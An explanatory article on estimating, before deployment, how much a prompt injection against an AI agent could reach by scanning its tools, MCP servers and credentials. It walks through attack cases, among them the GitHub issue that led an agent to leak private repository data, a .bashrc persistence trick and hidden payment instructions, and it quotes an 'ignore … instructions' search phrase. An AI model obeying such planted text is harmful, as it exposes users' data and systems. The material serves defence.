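# Static analysis of AI agent configurations to estimate how far a prompt injection could reach

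## What is the blast radius of a prompt injection, and why estimate it before deployment?

The blast radius of a prompt injection is everything an attacker could read, change or send if hidden instructions succeeded in steering an AI agent. Static analysis of the agent's configuration, called a configuration scan, can estimate this before the agent is deployed. The analyst examines the agent's settings, tools, connected servers, credentials and data access without running the agent on a task.

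### Agents, tools and indirect prompt injection

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions that do things like read a file or send an email. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools over a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. If a user connects a code-hosting server and an email server to one agent, the model has both sets of tools at once, regardless of who wrote them.

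The model chooses each action based on its context, which is all the text it is given at that moment, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the results of earlier tool calls. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the page's text enters the context alongside the request. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the agent writes instructions into a page, an email or a document that the agent later reads. The model may then act on those instructions as if the user had given them.

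*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers largely solved that problem with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate so that the database engine never interprets it as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. Developers can train a model to favour their own instructions, put markers around outside text, or run a detector over it. In David C's view, all of these try to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks one, and he thinks it quite possible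 that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", takes much the same view in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He points out that an attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in endless ways, so a filter that catches 95% of attacks still fails by the standards of web security. Later that year, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind broke twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one.

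If no one can guarantee that an injection will fail, the analyst has to consider what happens when one succeeds. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged system that a less privileged party might always be able to manipulate into misusing its privileges. He treats the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

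### The GitHub exploit of May 2025

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how ordinary the setup for a prompt injection attack can be. In its demonstration, a user had connected GitHub's official MCP server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application. The user owned one public repository, a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. The attacker only needed to be able to file an issue (a bug report or request) in the public repository, which anyone on GitHub can do.

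The attacker filed an issue containing instructions. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* quotes the opening, which praised the project, regretted that its author was not widely recognised, and proposed to fix this by reading the README file of all the author's repositories and adding a chapter. Nothing happened until the owner asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent fetched them through the MCP server, which brought the attacker's text into its context. The model, Claude 4 Opus, then read the private repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public one, where anyone could read it. The pull request listed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

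By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the sequence. But Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Every tool in the sequence worked as designed. The server returned the issues the model requested, opened private files that the user's account could open, and submitted the pull request. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* confirms that the proof of concept used no bug in the server, and that the agent could see the private material because the server works on the user's account. For the same reason, Invariant Labs held that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. The danger came from a combination of three things that were already in the configuration before the attack: a way to read text from strangers, a credential that covered private repositories, and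 a way to publish. Invariant Labs had found the exploit with an automated analyser that looks for such sequences, which it calls toxic agent flows.

### What the blast radius includes

In the GitHub case, the blast radius was larger than the leak. It included every repository the account could open and every write that the server's tools and the user's credential allowed, although the attacker in the demonstration used only a little of this access. The blast radius measures what an attacker could do if the injection works, not how likely it is to work.

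Two agents that read the same poisoned page can therefore put very different things at risk. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, rates a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk, because impact grows with the agent's privileges. Those privileges often exceed what the operator had in mind. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The blast radius depends on what the credential allows, even if the operator intended the agent to do less.

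Three kinds of tool matter most in tracing the blast radius. An untrusted-input tool can bring text written by outsiders into the context. A sensitive-data tool can read private data or secrets. An outbound tool can send data to a place an attacker can read. A tool can be of more than one kind; an email tool that reads and sends mail is all three. A chain is a sequence of steps, each allowed by the configuration, that leads from untrusted input to harm.

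### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known short test for a dangerous agent is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of June 2025, which combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. He argues that any agent with all three properties lets an attacker steal that data. He counts any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or shows the user a link to click as external communication, because each can pass information to an outsider. He also criticizes MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources, since no single vendor can protect them from the resulting combinations, although the GitHub server had all three properties by itself.

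Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, builds on the trifecta and turns it into a design limit. Within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three within a single context should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, Meta asks for supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

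The most important difference is in [C], which for the trifecta is external communication because the trifecta covers only data theft. The Rule of Two also counts changes of state, such as deleting a file, altering a record or making a payment, so it widens [B] from private data to sensitive systems. An agent that reads web pages and can delete records in a company's production database, but cannot send anything out, lacks the trifecta's third property. Yet it has all three properties under the Rule of Two, and it could do great damage if hijacked.

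Meta gives the example of Email-Bot, an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam message could direct it to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. The developer can remove the bot's exposure to untrusted input [A] by letting it process mail only from trusted senders, its access to sensitive data [B] by running it where there is none, or its ability to send mail freely [C] by limiting it to trusted recipients or having a person approve each draft.

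Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, warmly welcomes the wider rule but raises one objection. Meta's diagram had marked every pair of properties as "safe", yet an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even if it touches no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] may change state freely only where it can't affect anything critical to its user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what counts as "sensitive". An analyst who wrongly classes a system as not sensitive will count two properties and pass an agent that has three.

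Counting properties is also less precise than tracing chains. Meta allows an agent to change which two properties it has during a session. For instance, an agent can browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The agent has each of the three properties at some point in that session, but no path leads from outside text through private data to an outsider.

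### What attackers are doing on the public web

Good evidence now shows that people plant such instructions, and most of what they plant is crude. In April 2026, Google published a study based on Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for familiar phrases such as "ignore … instructions", had Google's Gemini model classify the intent of each match, and then reviewed the results by hand. They had to filter the raw matches because most came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

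In the remaining cases, some site owners wanted AI assistants to change their tone, as a prank, or to add useful context to a summary. Others promoted their own business or tried to drive AI crawlers away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data or delete files on a user's machine, and these looked like experiments by individuals. Google did not find significant use of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. It found a 32% relative increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, but this figure covers detected attempts and doesn't measure how many agents obeyed. Google gave no counts, so readers cannot tell how small the base was. The archive also omits most social media and does not include private inboxes or internal documents.

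*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Site operators had placed 80.6% of these injections. Searches of two engines that index internet-connected machines brought the total to about 15,400, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of that total. Around 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser does not display. Models rarely complied in the team's own summarisation tests. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. A search for known phrases will miss new wordings, so the count is better read as a minimum.

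Security companies report prompt injections with more serious aims. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. It also describes attempts to make unauthorised payments and destroy data. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which the hidden text in the advertisement had worked on a deployed ad-checking agent. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that Zscaler found sites with hidden text designed to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

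One case came closer to real damage. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the firm Forever Security found an instruction file for agents in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine. The file looked like engineering notes but directed the agent to install malware and send out session tokens. The firm says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful harm, then reproduced it on the widely used coding agents OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Forever Security sells protection against such attacks, so its emphasis warrants some caution.

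An operator can't use any of these surveys to estimate how often a particular agent will encounter an injection. For example, an agent that reads support tickets is exposed to anyone who chooses to write one, and the frequency of injections on web pages doesn't predict their frequency in those tickets.

### Three ways to assess an agent

Runtime monitoring observes the agent while it works. David C recommends logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. He notes that failed calls may expose an attacker who is still refining an attack. Monitoring is the only one of the three methods that deals with real attacks on the live system. But the agent already holds its credentials by the time monitoring begins, and an alert may arrive after the data has left the system.

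Attack testing, or red teaming, runs the agent against injections that the testers write or generate. A successful injection proves that the agent, as tested, can be hijacked in that way, but a failed one proves much less, and even a large number of successes can mislead. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. One collected 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, yet the model retrained on the larger collection was easier to hijack with new attacks than the one retrained on the smaller, and the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attributed this at least partly to repetition, since the tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked. The comparison used only 40 tasks, chosen because they were already known weak spots.

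An analyst can scan a configuration without running an attack, by working out which chains of actions the agent's tools, servers, credentials and data access permit. The result is an over-approximation, since it covers every behaviour the configuration permits, including some that never occur. A scan cannot show that a given model will follow a given injection, and it can miss anything the configuration leaves out. But its result does not depend on whether a tester thought of the right wording for an attack.

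Estimating the blast radius before deployment also lets an operator act on the result before any outside text enters the context and before users rely on the agent's tools. The operator can remove a tool, narrow a credential, split one agent into two, or decide not to deploy. David C advises that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. To make that judgement, the operator needs to know what the agent can reach.

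## What does a configuration scan read?

A configuration scan first lists everything the agent can use. Much of this information is in files on the machine where the agent runs. The rest has to come from the connected servers and the services that issued the agent's credentials.

How much the configuration files contain depends on the kind of agent. Mend.io's *Securing the New Control Plane* distinguishes coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code, runtime agents such as OpenClaw that users set up through files, and agents that developers write in code. For the first two, configuration files govern the system prompt, tool permissions, model settings and integrations. For agents written in code, much of this information is in the source code, so the analyst has to read it.

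### Settings files and launch commands

The program that runs the agent, known as the host, reads a settings file and connects to each MCP server in it. Here is an invented file for a developer called Dana, who wants an assistant that can work with her notes, her code on GitHub and her company's customer records:

```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "notes": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "example-file-server", "/home/dana"]
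    },
    "github": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-github"],
      "env": { "GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN": "github_pat_..." }
    },
    "customers": {
      "url": "ADDRESS OF THE VENDOR'S SERVER"
    }
  }
}
```

The `mcpServers` line opens the list of servers. Dana chose the names "notes", "github" and "customers" herself, so they are not evidence of what the servers do.

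A `command` line means the host starts the server as a program on Dana's machine. Here that program is `npx`, which downloads a package from a public registry and runs it, and `-y` skips the question of whether to install it. The configuration doesn't specify a version for either package, so a later launch may run different code from what the analyst examined. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, consider local servers the greater risk to the system because they run code on the user's machine. Their main concern with remote servers is access to data.

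The argument `/home/dana` lets the file server open Dana's entire home folder, although she named the server "notes". The `env` line passes the GitHub server a token. The prefix `github_pat_` marks it as a fine-grained token, which its owner can restrict to chosen repositories and permissions, but those restrictions are not in the file.

The `url` line points to a remote server and comes with no key. StepSecurity, a security company, publishes a real entry of this kind for its own server. Each user signs in through a browser, and each tool call can reach only what that user's role can access. If Dana is an administrator of the customer database, this entry could give access to more than the other two combined, and the file would not show it.

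The file also doesn't name any tools. The analyst can try to identify each server and look up its tools in a catalogue, but this often fails. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, collected 9,200 server entries from configuration files in public code repositories. They compared the package names, addresses and server names with a list of 78,302 candidate server projects, and matched 5,975 entries, or about 65%. They have not yet measured how many of the matches are correct, and they warn that one of their matching rules can pick the wrong server. Even after a match, the catalogue may have no tool list for the server. The team notes that this doesn't show the server has no tools, because the check may have been skipped or the connection may have failed.

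### Tools, skills and instruction files

When a host requests a server's list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and usually an input schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts. The schema can matter more than the name, because a tool called `send_report` might accept any email address or only one of two internal mailboxes.

Tounoussi and colleagues recorded tools called `get_issue`, `get_file_contents` and `create_pull_request` for the GitHub package in Dana's file. These tools perform the same kinds of action as those used in the GitHub exploit of May 2025.

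The analyst also has to read the tool descriptions, because the model reads them before it calls any tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a malicious server can therefore manipulate a model that never uses any of the server's tools. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) similarly concludes that reviewers need to know both which package someone installed and what authority its descriptions and parameters present to the agent. Any resources (data) and prompts (reusable instructions) that servers offer also belong in the inventory.

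Coding assistants read instructions from files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `.cursorrules`, and many agents can load skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of task. Mend.io checks such files for instructions to run downloaded code, read passwords, upload data or approve critical tasks automatically. Snyk, a security company that sells a scanner for skills, reports on its *Evo Agent Scan* product page that 13.4% of all agent skills contain at least one critical problem, which is a reason to include skills in a scan. That figure combines malware, prompt injection and exposed secrets, so it doesn't show how many skills are malicious.

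### Approvals, sandboxes, memory and other agents

Approval settings determine which tool calls a person must confirm before they run. The analyst records the setting for each tool, including any standing permission. A user who once clicked "Always Allow" has changed the configuration, even if the company's template still requires approval.

A sandbox restricts which files a program can open or which network addresses it can contact. Its rules are often outside the agent's settings, for example in a container definition or a company firewall, so the analyst has to collect them separately and note which programs they cover. A rule that confines the agent's command line may not confine an MCP server that the host starts as a separate program. A remote MCP server runs on someone else's machine, where the operator's sandbox has no effect.

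Memory stores keep text from one session to the next. If an agent saves part of a malicious web page today, it may read any instructions in it again next week during an unrelated task. The inventory should therefore record which agents can write to each store and which can read from it.

Links to other agents matter for the same reason. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example program with two agents that share a memory database. The research agent can search the web and hand work to an operations agent, which can send email through an MCP server. The research agent has no email tool, but text from a web page could reach the agent that does, through the handoff or the shared memory. The program sets `require_approval` to "always" for the email tool, which is the only control on that path.

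### From a credential to its reach

A token appears in a settings file as a string of characters, so the analyst has to look up what it can reach. The analyst finds the account behind the token, then the scopes or role that limit it, and then the records and actions they allow. A scope is a permission attached to a token, such as reading repositories, and a role is a set of permissions attached to an account.

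Puck Security's *geiger* (2026) is an open-source program that automates much of this work. It is mainly for assessing how serious a leaked credential is, but the same questions apply to a credential someone deliberately gave an agent. Geiger can recognise 166 types of credential offline, from their format or the name of the variable that holds them. By default it prints the requests it would make without sending them. If the user allows live requests, it first queries the issuing service to identify the credential's owner, then makes a few more requests to estimate how much the account can reach. For DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, it retrieves the account's email address and then counts the virtual machines.

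For Dana's GitHub token, the steps might look like this:

| Question | Invented answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of credential is it? | A fine-grained GitHub token | The prefix of the token |
| Does it still work? | Yes | GitHub |
| Whose account is it? | Dana's, which belongs to her employer's organisation | GitHub |
| What are its permissions? | Read 38 private repositories, write to 12 | GitHub |
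| What can the agent do with it? | Read code and issues, open pull requests | GitHub and the server's tool list |
| Does it lead to other credentials? | One repository contains a cloud key | The contents of the repository |

An offline scan can find a GitHub token, but the analyst can't tell whether it works, which account it belongs to or what it opens today without querying GitHub. Fine-grained GitHub tokens don't expose a list of scopes even then, so geiger checks the permissions on each repository and the account's organisation memberships instead. Some other credentials, such as JSON Web Tokens, reveal more offline. A JSON Web Token contains readable fields that usually identify the issuer, but they were set when the token was issued, and an administrator may have changed the account's role since then.

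Some credentials don't appear in any settings file. An agent on a cloud machine can often request one from the provider's metadata service, an internal address that gives programs on the machine their own identity. geiger has a separate mode for these credentials. A scan also has no stored key to examine when a user will sign in through a browser later, as with Dana's customer database, so the analyst has to look up the user's role in the service itself.

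A credential may also give access to other credentials. Anyone with a key to a secrets manager, a service that stores passwords and tokens, can reach everything those passwords and tokens unlock. In its more intrusive mode, geiger reads the stored secrets and examines each one. Puck Security still promises only a "likely impact", and leaves it to other tools to analyze in detail how an attacker could gain further cloud privileges.

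Live requests leave entries in the provider's audit logs, and the analyst needs authority to use the credential. They can also expose the credential if an attacker wrote part of the file. Some services run at an address that each customer chooses, so the scanner takes the address from the file and could send a real credential to one the attacker planted. geiger restricts credentials for many hosted services to the vendor's own domains. It cannot do this for software that customers host themselves, so it flags the destination instead.

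### Locating and classing sensitive data

For every tool that can read data, the analyst needs to know what data it can reach and how much harm disclosure would do. Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security*, the documentation for the company's enterprise scanner, counts personal communications, financial records and credentials as private data. These general categories are a starting point, but they don't show which database matters most to a particular company. geiger lets the operator supply a list of terms, such as the name of the billing system, and rates any credential that involves one of them as high or critical. For a database, the names of tables and columns may be enough to classify the contents without reading any records.

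A folder is harder to classify because its path doesn't show what is inside. Dana gave her file server access to `/home/dana` so that it could reach her notes, but developers' tools keep credentials in predictable places below the home folder. Puck Security lists many of these places, including files for Amazon's cloud, Docker, Git and the package registry npm, as well as SSH keys, which open remote machines. Secrets also end up in command histories, crash dumps and the old copies that code editors save. These credentials aren't in the `mcpServers` list, but the file server can open any that Dana's account can read. The scan needs to resolve each one in the same way as the GitHub token.

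The home folder may also contain the settings file. An attacker who got the agent to read that file and send out its contents would have Dana's GitHub token and could use it without the agent. The attacker could then take any action the token permits, not just those the GitHub server's tools offer. A program can't recover some other secrets, such as passwords in the macOS Keychain, just by opening a file.

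If Dana changed the path to a folder that held only her notes, the file server could no longer reach any of this. An analyst can only see the difference by listing the folder on the machine where the agent will run, because a test machine may have none of the same files.

### How Snyk Agent Scan builds its inventory

One example is MCP-Scan, a scanner that Invariant Labs launched in April 2025 and Snyk now publishes as Agent Scan. According to Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), the scanner's basic method is to search for MCP configuration files, connect to the servers listed in them and retrieve the tool descriptions.

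According to Snyk's *Agent Scan*, the program looks for settings files, MCP servers and skills in the standard locations of more than a dozen agents. It has to start each local server to retrieve the tool descriptions, so it runs the command and arguments in the settings file. In an interactive scan, it first shows the user the exact command and asks for consent. If the user declines, it records the refusal and doesn't start the server.

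Snyk does some of the analysis on its own machines, so the program sends it the tool names and descriptions, skills, and details of the agent applications. Snyk states that it does not store the contents or results of tool calls. TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, which reproduces Snyk's documentation for version 0.6 and later, adds that the program sends the server configurations after redacting any secrets. A company whose tool descriptions mention confidential systems may want to consider this before running a scan.

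"Static" therefore means only that the agent does not run. The scanner may still run every local server listed in the file. If an attacker puts a settings file with malware in its `command` line in a public repository, an analyst who scans the file and approves that command will install the malware. The `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers` option skips the consent prompts. Snyk recommends scanning untrusted configurations in a sandbox.

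Remote servers carry a different risk, because the newer version connects to the address in the file and sends the configured headers, which often contain a credential. If someone has changed the address in an otherwise genuine entry, the credential goes to the new address unless the user notices the change at the consent prompt.

A sandbox reduces the danger but can make the inventory less complete, because a server may fail to start without its usual credentials, or may offer fewer tools. Instead of starting local servers, Snyk's enterprise product looks them up in a catalogue of servers Snyk has already assessed. It contacts only remote servers. Snyk marks a component "Discovery only" if the scanner found it but could not finish assessing it. This can happen when a local server is missing from the catalogue, a remote server requires a credential the scanner doesn't have, or the settings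 file is unreadable. Such a component has no risk score, which a reader could easily mistake for a low one.

The scanner can also miss a settings file entirely. Configurations may apply to a whole machine, one user or one project, or come inside a plugin. The coverage table in TypingMind's copy of the documentation shows that the scanner finds servers in a user's own settings for Google's Gemini CLI, but not in project settings or extensions. An analyst should compare a scanner's coverage with the places where the agent loads its configuration.

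### The agent bill of materials

The finished inventory needs a standard format so that other people can check and update it. For ordinary software, that format is a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components with their versions and dependencies. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets, and several proposals from 2026 extend the idea to agents.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an entry for each MCP server with its name, version, a checksum identifying the exact file, and permissions such as reading one folder and writing to another. The survey describes this as a concept that is not yet a ratified standard. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) extends existing bills of materials for software and models with fields for what an agent has authority to do, including tool permissions, memory,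 credential scope, approval gates and communication with other agents.

A list of these components can't show a chain unless it also records how they connect. In the program by Wang and colleagues, a plain list would contain two agents, a web search tool, an email tool, an approval rule and a memory store. If the developer deleted the handoff and stopped the research agent from using the shared memory, text from the web could no longer reach the email tool by either route, but the list would be the same. The list also wouldn't show whether the approval rule applied to the email tool or to the web search. The existing tools that Wang and colleagues tested recorded few or none of these connections.

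*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) instead represents the bill of materials as a graph. Its nodes are components collected from the code, configuration files, prompts, tool descriptions, skills and storage settings, and its links show dependencies and the ways information can pass between agents. For Dana's assistant, the graph would link the GitHub token to the GitHub server, and the file server to the settings file where the token is stored.

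## How does a scanner decide what each tool can do?

Once the inventory is complete, the scanner labels each tool by what it could do for an attacker, then uses these labels to search for chains. It can miss a real chain if a label is missing, and false labels can make it report chains that no attacker could follow.

### The labels

To find chains of tools that could steal data, a scanner needs three labels: untrusted input, sensitive data and outbound. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three labels under different names.

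The scanner also needs a label for tools that change state, since some attacks do damage without stealing data. Zhao and colleagues describe an attack in which a hidden instruction in a chat channel gets the agent to add a line to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal. The added line downloads and runs the attacker's script. A tool that can write to the home folder may therefore let an attacker run code.

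Tools that run code directly need their own label because they can do everything the other tools can. Zhao and colleagues give the example of `execute-command`, which an attacker could use to download a web page containing instructions, print a settings file containing keys, and upload those keys to another server. Only the user's account and any sandbox around the tool limit what it can do.

A tool that fetches web pages also needs more than one label, because it sends data out as well as bringing text in. Its description might mention only the fetching, as in "Fetches a URL from the internet", but the tool has to send the address to the server that hosts the page. If an attacker persuades the agent to request a page on the attacker's server with a stolen token added to the end of the address, the server receives the token even if it returns an empty page. This is why Willison counts any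 web request as external communication.

The table below labels some tools Dana's assistant might have, plus a page fetcher and a command tool she might add later.

| Tool | Untrusted input | Sensitive data | Outbound | Changes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the home folder | Yes, if the folder holds downloads | Yes | No | No |
| Read a GitHub issue | Yes, if outsiders can file issues | Yes, in private repositories | No | No |
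| Open a pull request | Possibly, in the reply | No | Yes, if the repository is public | Yes |
| Fetch a web page | Yes | Only if it can open internal addresses | Yes, through the address | Usually no |
| Run a command | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a sandbox blocks the network | Yes |

The conditional entries depend on the folder, account and network rules in the inventory, so a scanner can't settle them from the tool's description alone. A cautious scanner assigns the label unless the configuration shows that it doesn't apply.

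### Keyword rules

The simplest way to label a tool's capabilities is to search for telltale words. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a scanner that does this, mcp-sec-audit. Its rulebook lists words and patterns for each capability. For example, `subprocess.run` in Python code indicates that a tool can run commands, and `open(..., 'w')` that it can write files. The scanner searches the server's Python code and tool descriptions for these patterns, then adds up the capabilities it finds, weighted by severity, to give a risk score. This takes seconds, and an analyst can see which words led to each label.

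The team tested the scanner on MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions. It detected 367 of the 491 samples, or 74.7%. The other 124 contained no explicit sign of a capability. The team also reports a 100% detection rate where such signs are present, but this is almost guaranteed because the scanner searches for them. The risk scores were also low for a collection of attacks, with 92.3% rated "low" and the rest "medium".

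Keyword rules flag some harmless tools and miss some dangerous ones. A rule for "delete" would match the description of a tool that "never deletes anything", but would miss one that "clears old entries". In code, a rule can miss a dangerous function that the program calls indirectly. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard acknowledge both kinds of error, but they tested no harmless servers, so they can't say how often mcp-sec-audit raises a false alarm.

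mcp-sec-audit was also tested on nine deliberately vulnerable servers from another project. By searching code and descriptions, it detected both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it can't yet analyze JavaScript. All seven scored 0.0, as if they were harmless, although one lets an attacker run arbitrary code.

The scanner can also run a server in a container, send it hostile inputs and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and which network connections it makes. In this mode it detected all nine vulnerable servers. However, five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to hidden instructions. The scanner may have been reacting to ordinary behaviour that these servers share, such as what they do at start-up. Testing it on harmless servers would show whether it was.

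### A language model that reads descriptions

A language model can classify "clears old entries" as deletion. Zhao and colleagues used one to label tools from 1,360 servers. They collected the servers from two hosting platforms and one public list, keeping only those that a user can start with a single command. They connected to each server and retrieved 12,230 tools in total. For each server, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o all the tool descriptions and input schemas together. The model produced a summary, a rationale and labels for each tool. Three reviewers checked the answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. The analysis flagged 5,666 tools (46%) as potentially useful to an attacker.

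GPT-4o assigned 98.0% of the labels that the reviewers judged correct, and the reviewers agreed with 85.5% of the labels it assigned. It was least precise on outbound tools, at 81.1%. It usually erred by assigning too many labels, which is safer than assigning too few when the aim is to avoid missing a chain. But the reviewers saw the model's reasoning and answer before deciding, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it. They also judged the tools from their descriptions, so these figures don't show whether the tools behave as described.

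Analysts can't always get a server's code. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry, of which 3,007 were listed with a remote address but neither a package to download nor a link to the source code. In September 2026 the team presented MCPSEC, a detector that uses only tool names, descriptions and input schemas. It covers only one label, untrusted input, which applies to tools that could carry an outsider's text into the model's context.

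MCPSEC works in two stages, the first of which over-approximates on purpose. In this stage, a language model lists the places where a server's data might come from or be stored, including plausible ones that the descriptions don't mention. It then predicts how data moves through each tool and whether an outsider could have written any of it. An ordinary program joins these predictions into paths and checks that each one leads from an outside source to the tool's output.

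In the second stage, the model rates each path on four points:

- whether the attacker's text would arrive intact;
- how easily an attacker could place text in the source;
- whether the output can carry sentences, as opposed to a number or an identifier;
- whether the server filters out instructions.

If a path looks exploitable, MCPSEC flags the tool and writes a short attack scenario that an analyst can test later.

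Zhang and colleagues evaluated MCPSEC on 177 tools from 20 widely used servers. To find out which tools were actually vulnerable, they placed a harmless marker in sources they controlled, such as an issue or a message, and checked whether it appeared in the tool's output. They then replaced the marker with injection text inside their own copy of the server, so that no outsider would encounter it, and confirmed 95 vulnerable tools. A tool counted as vulnerable if the injection text reached its output in a usable form, whether or not a model would have followed it.

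Using GPT-5.4, MCPSEC identified 94 of the 95 confirmed tools at an average cost of $1.65 per server. But it flagged 143 tools altogether, or 81% of the sample, and a scanner that flagged every tool would have found all 95. The team also had the same model assess each tool and then revise its answer if it chose to. This simpler procedure flagged 98 tools and found 81 of the 95. MCPSEC found 13 more confirmed tools than the simpler procedure, but it also flagged 32 more that nobody confirmed.

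The unconfirmed flags may still be correct. Testing some tools would have required a paid account, deleted something or exposed other users to the test, so the team treats the remaining 82 tools in the sample as unknown. At least 66% of MCPSEC's flags were correct.

Collaboration services such as GitHub accounted for 12 of the simpler procedure's 14 misses. It classified each operation as a whole and labeled actions such as merging a pull request as trusted. MCPSEC classified each field in the reply and flagged the pull request's title because it may come from another user. An analyst who labels tools by hand can make the same mistake by assuming that a tool that writes data doesn't also return untrusted content.

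Evaluators compared MCPSEC's 143 attack scenarios with the source code and judged 35 implausible and three only partly plausible. In 24 of these 38 cases, the server reduced the outside text to something like an identifier, a count or a status code. Tool descriptions usually cover a tool's purpose in much more detail than its output. The evaluators then ran the tools and found that 104 of the 143 passed on outside text, word for word or reformatted.

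The labels also depend on which model the scanner uses. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with two other models, both identified all 95 confirmed tools, but one flagged 154 tools and the other 164. An operator who changes a scanner's model may see new findings even though the agent's configuration is the same.

### Confirming labels by running the tools

Zhao and colleagues then ran the tools that their capability analysis had flagged. They connected the servers to Cursor, a coding assistant, and for each label, wrote a request that named the tool to use. Where possible, they planted recognizable material, such as a fake secret for a sensitive-data tool to read. They used GPT-4o to determine from the chat logs whether the tool had done what its label implied, and three reviewers checked the results.

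This confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of all those collected and 19% of those flagged. In total, 370 servers (27.2%) had at least one confirmed tool. Of the confirmed tools, 472 had only the untrusted-input label, 391 only the sensitive-data label and 180 only the outbound label. The other 19 had two or three labels.

Testing confirmed 1,062 of the 5,666 flagged tools. Some of the other 4,604 (81%) probably couldn't do what their descriptions suggested, but others were not tested properly. About 30% of the servers required tokens for outside services, and many of those services were hard to sign up for because they asked for a credit card or a company account. Other servers needed a database or other software that was hard to set up, and several did not run reliably even when configured correctly. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of the unconfirmed tools ran without showing the capability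 and how many they could not test properly.

A tool that reads messages from a company's chat service may fail on a researcher's laptop because a token is missing, yet work in the company's own agent, where the operator may already have that token. An analyst should therefore treat an unconfirmed label as unresolved, and remove it only if the tool ran under realistic conditions and its code or behaviour shows that the tool lacks the capability.

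The confirmed figures may also be too low for outbound tools. The team labelled only six of the 487 confirmed untrusted-input tools as outbound too. If a request for a web page can leak data through its address, many more should probably have both labels. The results for a popular Hacker News server are also inconsistent, because a table lists nine of its tools as outbound and none as untrusted input, while the text says the server has many tools that bring in outside content.

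### From labelled tools to working attacks

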